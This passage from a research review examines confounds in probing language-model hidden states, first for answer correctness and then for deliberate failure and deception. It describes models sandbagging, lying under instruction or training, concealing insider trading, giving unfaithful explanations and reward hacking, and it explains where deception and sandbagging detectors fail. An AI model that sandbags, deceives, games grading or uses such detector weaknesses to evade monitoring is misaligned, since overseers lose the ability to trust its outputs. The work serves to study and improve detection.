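| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The self-judgement direction scored above chance in all eight tests, with every 95% interval entirely above 0.5. The correctness direction scored below chance in all eight, and seven of its intervals were entirely below 0.5.

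Lu also built a direction from correctness labels alone by averaging the difference between the correct and the incorrect answer to each question, a simple form of the difference probe described earlier. The direction ranked endorsed wrong answers above rejected correct ones in all eight tests, with an AUROC of 0.567 to 0.874. Training on same-question pairs did not stop it from following the model's belief.

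On held-out questions within a single subject, the self-judgement direction scored between 0.649 and 0.915, while the correctness direction scored below 0.5 in seven of the eight cases. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, where correctness scored 0.693 and self-judgement 0.652. There seems to be some signal of correctness in that case, but it did not carry over to films, where the same model's correctness direction scored 0.222.

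The pattern also held on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and TruthfulQA, where Lu inserted the answer letters instead of sampling them. When Lu replaced "Yes" and "No" with the letters X and Y and averaged over both ways of assigning them, the self-judgement direction still outperformed the correctness direction in all 16 tests, so a model's tendency to say "Yes" does not explain the pattern.

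### How difficulty returns

Although Lu sampled the answers in same-question pairs, the conflict cases mostly come from different questions. In the film data above, only 45 pairs contain both a rejected correct answer and an endorsed wrong one. Most rejected correct answers come from questions where the model rejected both answers, and most endorsed wrong answers from questions where it endorsed both. If models reject more answers to questions that look hard, a direction that detects only difficulty could rank C above B.

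In the first of two controls for this, Lu estimated the directions from differences between answers to the same question, which cancels whatever the two answers share. The gap between the two AUROCs stayed positive in all eight tests and changed by at most 0.026. This control removes difficulty from the fitting but not from the conflict cases used for testing.

For the second control, Lu used all four cells of the test data and gave each question its own constant in a regression, so only differences between answers to the same question counted. Self-judgement still had a larger effect than correctness on the scores from both directions in all eight tests, so difficulty can't explain the main result.

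### What a score below chance means

A direction can score below chance on the conflict cases and still contain information about correctness. Suppose a model's hidden states contain a single estimate of whether its answer is right, and the model says "Yes" whenever the estimate exceeds one half. The estimate could predict correctness well on ordinary answers. But in the conflict cases, every correct answer has an estimate below one half and every wrong answer has one above it, so the estimate's AUROC for correctness is exactly 0.

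The estimate contains no information about correctness beyond the verdict. Lu's regression suggests that the real hidden states may contain a little. With the question and the verdict held constant, correct answers scored higher on the transferred correctness direction in all eight tests, though the effect of self-judgement was two to four times as large. The remaining effect could still reflect belief, because Lu treats "Yes" probabilities of 0.72 and 0.99 as the same verdict, and correct answers may receive higher "Yes" probabilities.

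Lu tested only directions made from differences between averages. A nonlinear probe, or a linear one trained to separate B from C, might find a signal of correctness that these directions do not capture.

### When crossing is better than matching

The pairs in the first and last rows of the opening table are already matched on the verdict. A researcher could test a probe on those 423 pairs alone, where a score based only on the model's "Yes" or "No" would get 50%. But a win rate above 50% could come from either a real signal of correctness or the model's firmer belief in the correct answers.

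In the conflict cases, any remaining influence of belief lowers a correctness probe's score. An AUROC above 0.5 is therefore strong evidence for a correctness signal, even if the measure of belief is crude. Crossing works better when the rival variable is hard to measure precisely and a researcher wants to show that the target signal outweighs it. It is a poor way to find a weak signal, because the rival variable can hide it. Matching is better for that, if the rival variable is measured well enough.

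The main cost is data. If one kind of conflict case is much rarer than the other, the 95% margin of error for an AUROC near 0.5 is about

0.57 / √n,

where n is the number of the rarer kind. A margin of 0.05 requires about 130 such cases, however many there are of the other. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 142,848 answers to the film questions, and after Lu's selection only 143 correct answers that it rejected remained. In the X/Y test on MMLU, OLMo-3-7B had just four. Its self-judgement AUROC there was 0.841, with an interval from 0.504 to 0.984.

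The selected cases are also unusual. Only 362 of the 5,549 mathematics problems remained for OLMo-3-7B. Of the rest, 3,965 were dropped because the model's eight attempts did not include both a usable correct answer and a usable incorrect one, and 1,222 because it did not judge both answers confidently. Lu's results therefore describe questions that a model sometimes gets right and on which it judges both answers confidently. They do not estimate how often ordinary correctness probes go wrong. Relaxing the confidence threshold kept many more answers and weakened the pattern somewhat, but did not remove it.

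### Recall instead of truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is drawing on what it has learned about the subject of the question, rather than whether its answer is correct. For example, a model that has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" may say that he was born there. It produces this error much as it produces a true statement about him, whereas a wrong birthplace for someone it has learned little about is closer to a guess.

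Researchers asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for people's parents, spouses and birth dates. For each wrong answer, they stopped later tokens from drawing information from the person's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called the error "associated" if the change exceeded the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" if it didn't. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

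The table shows how well three predictors separated each kind of error from correct answers in Llama.

| Predictor | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the final token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views are a property of the question, so much of the probe's 0.93 could come from recognising obscure people. The associated errors are a fairer test because page views hardly distinguish them from correct answers, so the two groups are roughly matched on fame. On this test, the probe's score falls to 0.69.

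That is still clearly above chance, with an interval of 0.66 to 0.72, so the hidden states contain something besides recall and fame, though not necessarily truth. For instance, if the model gets birth dates wrong more often than spouses, a probe could score higher by detecting which of the two the question is about. The definition of an associated error may also help the probe, because these errors all depend on the name more than the average correct answer does.

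The kind of error also affects how well refusal training generalizes. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. When they trained it on questions that had led to associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

### Uncertainty and correctness

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, grouped MMLU questions by both the correctness of the model's answer and the entropy of its probabilities over the four answer options. They compared the lowest-entropy quarter of questions with the highest-entropy quarter. They used sparse autoencoders instead of a probe. A sparse autoencoder breaks a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

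A feature counted as "pure uncertainty" if it was significantly more active on uncertain correct answers than on confident correct ones. It counted as "pure incorrectness" if it was more active on confident wrong answers than on confident correct ones, and as "confounded" if it passed both tests. Llama-3.1-8B had 700 pure uncertainty features, 255 pure incorrectness features and 102 confounded features. The researchers then set selected features to zero and measured the effect.

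- Removing a single pure uncertainty feature lowered accuracy by up to 10.2 percentage points.
- Of the 137 pure incorrectness features tested, 68% had almost no effect on accuracy.
- Removing 55 confounded features together raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut average entropy from 0.824 to 0.205.

Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty and correctness are distinct internal phenomena, but the evidence for a separate representation of correctness is weak. Pure incorrectness features predicted correctness at close to chance. The best internal predictor of errors was a set of three confounded features, which also tracked uncertainty. Their AUROC was 0.787, slightly below the 0.805 for entropy alone.

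The label "pure" also depends on a non-significant test, which does not show that a feature is unrelated to uncertainty. When the researchers split the questions at the median entropy, which added the middle half of the data, only 7.5% of Llama's pure incorrectness features kept that label, and most were reclassified as confounded.

Patel and colleagues also do not control for difficulty, because each question has one answer and the four groups contain different questions. They acknowledge that their features may encode difficulty or subject. They raised accuracy to 81% on 53% of the questions by answering only when the three confounded features predicted success, but choosing the easier questions would have a similar effect.

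### Where the three accounts differ

All three studies find that a contrast between correct and incorrect answers also picks up something other than correctness, but they differ on what it is. A model might well endorse an associated error, but Cheang and colleagues did not ask their models for a verdict. Belief also differs from low uncertainty. In Lu's film data, rejected correct answers had higher average token probabilities than endorsed wrong ones in all four models, with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.69, so token probability carried some information about correctness that the verdict did not. On mathematics, the endorsed wrong answers had the higher probabilities.

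*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) supports Lu's account with another crossed design, which crosses correctness with the model's later decision to commit to its answer or abstain. A probe for correctness levelled off at an AUROC of about 0.66, roughly what the model's stated confidence and token probabilities achieved together. The decision to commit or abstain was much easier to decode.

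Other results suggest a separate signal of error. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), 65% of wrong solutions combined high stated confidence with a probe score that indicated an error. Lu's directions did the reverse with wrong answers that the model endorsed. But a model that states high confidence almost everywhere provides few low-confidence solutions for comparison, and a full test also needs correct solutions that the model doubts. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compares clean and corrupted versions of the same problem and reports that probes detect errors that confidence misses. The researchers inserted those errors, so the probes may react to an odd number in the text rather than to a mistake the model made and believed.

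The sharpest disagreement is about geometry. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites work by Miao and Ungar in which an accuracy probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the direction for stated confidence. By the algebra above, if the effects were perpendicular, the correctness direction would rank conflict cases correctly within a subject, but it did not in seven of Lu's eight cases. Stated confidence and a yes/no verdict may correspond to different directions. Measuring both on the same answers, along with token probability and dependence on the subject's name, would show which of them a correctness probe tracks.

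## Telling deliberate failure and deception from inability

Researchers usually define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false. The model's belief in its answer is therefore part of what a lie detector should measure, although it confounds a correctness probe. But honest mistakes are also false, and a wrong answer is scored the same whether the model failed on purpose or found the question too hard. A detector trained on right and wrong answers may therefore seem to detect intent when it is detecting inability.

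### The comparison needed

The researcher measures the model's solve rate on each question under a neutral prompt, then asks the same questions under a prompt that tells the model to fail or rewards it for failing. Wrong answers under the neutral prompt are honest errors. A wrong answer under the second prompt is a deliberate error if the model reliably solves that question under the neutral one. The table shows how four simple detectors would score each group of answers.

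| Group of answers | Detects difficulty | Detects incorrectness | Detects the instruction | Detects deliberate failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable question, neutral prompt, right | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Solvable question, told to fail, wrong | Low | High | High | High |
| Solvable question, told to fail, right | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Too hard, neutral prompt, wrong | High | High | Low | Low |

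Comparing deliberate errors with honest ones holds incorrectness constant, but the two groups can still differ in question difficulty or in the instruction given to the model. Suppose 90% of the deliberate errors and 20% of the honest ones are on easy questions. A score that detects only whether a question is easy then has an AUROC of 0.85. Adding ordinary correct answers to easy questions to the test would show that the score doesn't detect deliberate failure, because those answers get the same high score.

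Comparing deliberate errors with right answers to the same questions under the neutral prompt controls for difficulty, but the answers still differ in correctness and in whether the model was instructed to fail. Comparing the errors with right answers the model gave despite that instruction is stricter, because incorrectness is then the only simple alternative explanation for what a probe detects.

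A probe can pass all three comparisons by adding up incorrectness and the instruction, since deliberate errors are the only group in the table with both. To rule this out, the researcher also needs honest errors on questions that the model usually gets right. Using average probe scores on the same questions, the researcher computes

(told to fail, wrong − told to fail, right) − (neutral, wrong − neutral, right).

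If incorrectness and the instruction each add a fixed amount to the probe's score, the result is zero. A positive result means the probe responds more strongly to errors under the instruction, as a detector of deliberate failure should. Deliberate errors may still differ from accidental ones in other ways, such as being less plausible. The comparison also needs accidental errors, which are scarce. At a solve rate of 0.9, twenty neutral attempts produce about two.

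### Checking that the model could have answered

Some errors under the instruction would have happened without it. If a model solves a question on 90% of neutral attempts and fails it on 80% of attempts under the instruction, up to one in eight of those failures may be due to inability. If the neutral solve rate is 50% and the failure rate under the instruction is 90%, inability may account for more than half of the failures.

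In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) kept only trivia questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then asked each question once with a prompt that encouraged honesty and once with a prompt that encouraged lying, so the two conditions don't differ in question difficulty.

The strength of such a check depends on the number of neutral attempts. Requiring one correct answer in one attempt lets through half of the questions with a solve rate of 0.5. Requiring eight out of eight lets through only 0.4% of them, but it also discards 57% of questions with a solve rate of 0.9. On multiple-choice questions, the researcher should reorder the options between attempts, because a model that doesn't know the answer may guess the same letter every time.

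Random variation can also make errors look like lies. Suppose a model gets a question right on 60% of attempts, whatever the prompt. It will be right on a neutral attempt and wrong on a later attempt under pressure 24% of the time. At a solve rate of 95%, this happens about 5% of the time. If labels are based on one attempt of each kind, errors are therefore mislabeled as lies most often at medium difficulty, which makes difficulty a confounder again.

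Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They asked models a question neutrally, asked it again under pressure, and treated contradictions as candidate lies. A second model, given the correct answers, then reviewed the candidates, and about 25% of the labels changed. The problem was worst for sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. Many of those changes in answer seemed random.

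### The instruction as a new confounder

When a prompt tells a model to fail, the hidden states of later tokens carry information about the instruction. A probe can therefore detect the instruction even if it reads only those of the answer tokens. If the model fails exactly when the prompt tells it to, no analysis can separate the instruction from the failure, as in the earlier case of perfect aliasing.

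The best-known deception probes are trained on pairs of examples that differ only in the prompt. The researcher gives the model the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The researcher discards the last five tokens, so the text ends at "The blue whale is the", before the word that makes the statement true or false. The two classes therefore do not differ in difficulty or truth. But the label records only which prompt the model received, so evidence that the probe detects deception has to come from tests in other situations.

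In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tested deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for Apollo Research. In one test, the model acted as a trading agent and concealed insider trading. In another, it deliberately underperformed on questions about dangerous knowledge. The probes distinguished honest from deceptive responses with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. They caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses.

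Cooney and colleagues later found that the released code had set this threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of each response's average score. After they corrected this, the share of deceptive responses caught in a role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The error does not affect the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold.

A high AUROC does not show what the probes detect. Apollo Research's project summary, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), acknowledges that the main probe may partly detect text about deception. The probe fired much less on unrelated chat but sometimes fired on honest confessions of earlier deception. GPT-4o, which saw only the transcript, did about as well as the best probes. The visible text was enough to identify most of the deception in these tests, so the results are weak evidence that the probes detect a hidden intention.

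### Transfer to a smaller model

In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) applied the same training method to Gemma 2 9B. They compared the original pair of prompts with pairs written for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. The table gives AUROCs for four of their ten test sets, two of which come from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure.

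| Test set | Original prompt pair | Best targeted pair |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game, with explicit instructions to lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The original probe was nearly perfect when the prompt told the model to lie, but close to chance on sandbagging. On the known facts from MASK, it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The figures for the targeted pairs are somewhat too high because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best pair for each test set by its results on that set.

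Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The choice of prompt pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the training statements. They take this as evidence that the probes capture deceptive intent instead of the content of the statements, but a probe that detected only features of the instruction would show the same pattern.

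### Removing the textual evidence

One way to test for this reliance is to remove the tokens that reveal the behaviour from the probe's input. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* did so for system prompts and written reasoning in tests of sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. The probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

Filtering is an imperfect control because the hidden states of the remaining tokens can still carry information from the removed ones. The study therefore trained models to sandbag or show bias without mentioning it in their output. On these models, probes scored 0.51 for sandbagging, down from 0.89 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.58 for bias, down from 0.74. The original probes probably relied heavily on the text. But the training may also have changed how the models process the task, which could account for some of the drop.

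Another option is to match the vocabulary. *The Illusion of Intent* compares harmless and malicious prompts that share their words but differ in purpose. It reports that removing the most predictive words reduced the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10. This is far below chance, so the probes still had some information but ranked harmless prompts above malicious ones, perhaps because the remaining words had the opposite association in training.

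Studies also need to control for prompt format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* varied format and context independently and found that probes meant to detect whether a model recognises a test responded overwhelmingly to the structured layout of benchmarks. If a sandbagging study takes its deliberate errors from formal tests and its honest errors from free conversation, a probe could likewise separate them by format alone.

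### Same-model controls

The source of the text can reveal the label. If one model writes the honest answers and another writes the deceptive ones, a detector can succeed by recognising each model's style, even when the answers are matched by question.

Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, found that sandbagging detectors that use text embeddings can rely on which model wrote an answer. The detectors caught 89% of the deceptive answers (95% interval 82% to 94%) when the test mixed models, but 2% (0% to 8%) when the honest and deceptive answers came from the same model. The classifiers also separated one model's honest answers from another's with high accuracy.

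A method that checks consistency across contexts caught 67% of the deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 5%, so the answers contained some usable signal even though the embedding detectors failed. Lin and colleagues also found that a model acting as a monitor tended to treat incorrect answers as suspicious.

These detectors use text instead of hidden states, but a probing study needs the same control if it compares an ordinary model with one trained to sandbag. The training may change the hidden states on every question, including those the sandbagging model answers honestly. Comparing the two models' honest answers would show how well the probe can tell the models apart when neither is sandbagging.

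### Models trained to lie

A model trained to lie can do so without a visible instruction. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 such models with 27 billion parameters each. In one group, each model held a belief about the user's gender and used it when relevant, for example to choose French word endings, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly. The control questions had the same form but concerned things the model really did not know, such as the user's hair colour.

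The researchers kept training examples only if the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They then tested several detectors, including two probes (the Apollo method and a new version that reads the hidden state as the model answers "did you lie?"). A third detector used the model's yes/no probabilities on 50 unrelated follow-up questions. The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers left unflagged, so chance is 0.5.

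| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo method | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo method's balanced accuracy was close to chance on trained lies, but its AUROC was 0.75, so its scores still contained useful information. Part of the failure came from the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary chats.

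The training explains only some of the decline. The Apollo method's balanced accuracy was already 0.50 on an ordinary model prompted to hide its knowledge of the user's gender. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the same test, so its weaker results on the trained models probably come from the training.

A separate model that read the written reasoning did best on trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours this model because the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

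### Why the labels are uncertain

The comparison assumes that a model under pressure still believes what it said under a neutral prompt. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this assumption can fail and that researchers currently lack examples they can label with confidence.

A prompt can change what a model believes, which makes deception harder to identify. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept to this identity under most questioning, but a prompt to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt changed the model's belief about itself, so its false answers were better described as honest.

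Role-play can also be mistaken for deception. In one MASK prompt, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding a facility beneath the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described the agent's posture and steady gaze, as a novelist would. MASK counts the denial as dishonest, although the model may have been writing fiction without intending to mislead anyone.

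A model can also give false answers by reflex. If it is trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice, it may respond to the name without intending to deceive her. A probe for deceptive intent could fail on this model because there is no such intent to detect.

A model can fail deliberately without hiding it. In another test, the prompt warned that a correct answer would help the user make a weapon, and asked for a reply of a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. The errors were deliberate, but the model was hardly trying to deceive. A study should therefore label deliberate failure and its concealment separately.

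Labels based on written reasoning are clearer when the reasoning includes the model's intention. But Smith and colleagues point out that this method labels all unstated deception as honest. A probe could then score well by detecting words about deception, and the test would not show that it misses unstated deception.

Errors in the answer key add further noise. Cooney and colleagues examined a dataset built from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The dataset labels a model as lying if it answers a question correctly under harmless phrasings and incorrectly under a harmful one. An automated review disputed 34% of the lie labels, compared with 13% of the honest ones. The reviewer can be wrong too, but a detector could learn from a gap this large instead of learning to detect lying.

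### Scoring below chance

The principle borrowed from neuropsychology, that avoiding right answers requires knowing them, identifies deliberate failure without a probe. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *a* of the questions, avoids all of those answers, and guesses on the rest. With *m* options per question, its expected score is

(1 − a) / m.

If *a* is 0.3 and each question has two options, the expected score is 35%. A guesser has about a 0.2% chance of scoring that low on 100 questions. With ten options, the expected score is 7% instead of 10%, and a guesser has about a 21% chance of scoring that low on 100 questions. The test therefore needs many more questions when each has many options.

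Difficulty alone pulls a model's score towards chance, not below it. But a model that is trying its best can still score below chance if a common misconception makes a wrong option attractive. Researchers should therefore compare the result with the model's score on the same questions under a neutral prompt. A score above chance is weak evidence of honesty, since few people who fake impairment score below chance.

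*Below-Chance Blindness* tested the principle on three small models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Each model was told to underperform deliberately on 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored below chance, and the lowest accuracy was 15.6%.

Qwen and Phi mostly ignored the instruction to underperform. Their accuracy fell to as little as 2.4% and 3.0% when they were told to choose the least likely option, which showed they could avoid right answers. Llama did underperform, but mainly by choosing options E and F, which made up 58% of its answers. On physics questions where E was the right answer, its accuracy rose by almost 33 points.

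In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) rotated the options on 2,000 questions to check whether their content could explain the preference. Llama chose E on 51.2% of questions before the rotation and 49.9% after it. But it gave the same letter both times on only 37.3% of individual questions, below the 50% that Cacioli had set in advance as the threshold for confirming a fixed position rule.

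After the rotation, Llama chose E 72.1% of the time when E was right. If E was right on about a tenth of the questions, Llama chose E about 47% of the time when E was wrong. Llama was therefore more likely to choose E when E was right, which is the opposite of avoiding the right answer.

Llama could solve many of the questions it failed under the instruction, so these failures would count as deliberate errors in the comparison above. A probe could identify many of them by detecting that the model is about to answer E. Using the same mix of answer letters for deliberate and honest errors would prevent this.

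Other behavioural tests can help check the labels. *Sandbag Detection Through Model Impairment* adds random noise to a model's weights. This can considerably improve a sandbagging model's score, and inability is a poor explanation for such an improvement. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used item response theory to look for unusual patterns of success and failure. This method detected selective sandbagging much better than uniform underperformance. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* derives a statistical test from the sequence of a model's scores.

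### Unfaithful reasoning and reward hacking

Hopkins and colleagues also studied explanations that leave out the real reason for an answer. They gave models examples in which a star marked the correct option, then put the star next to a wrong one. If a model chose the starred option and justified it without mentioning the star, they labelled the explanation a lie.

A model probably relies on the star more often when it is unsure of the answer, so a detector could succeed by recognising hard questions. Hopkins and colleagues add that the model may have no access to the reason for its choice, which would make its explanation wrong but not a lie.

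One study fine-tuned Gemma 3 models as detectors instead of training probes. On kinds of lie included in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on other kinds it stayed at 0.70 to 0.75. Detectors trained on other lies almost never recognised sandbagging. This suggests that the detectors learned features specific to each setting, but the study did not test whether difficulty was one of them.

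None of these studies holds difficulty equal while probing for unfaithful reasoning or for reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting the way a task is graded. Difficulty may affect reward hacking in the opposite way from sandbagging, because a model has more reason to exploit the grading when it can't solve the task properly. If a model sometimes solves a task honestly and sometimes exploits the grading, a researcher can compare the two kinds of attempt at that same task. For unfaithful reasoning, the researcher can measure how often the model solves each question without the star, then take questions with equal solve rates and compare those where the model followed the star with those where it didn't.
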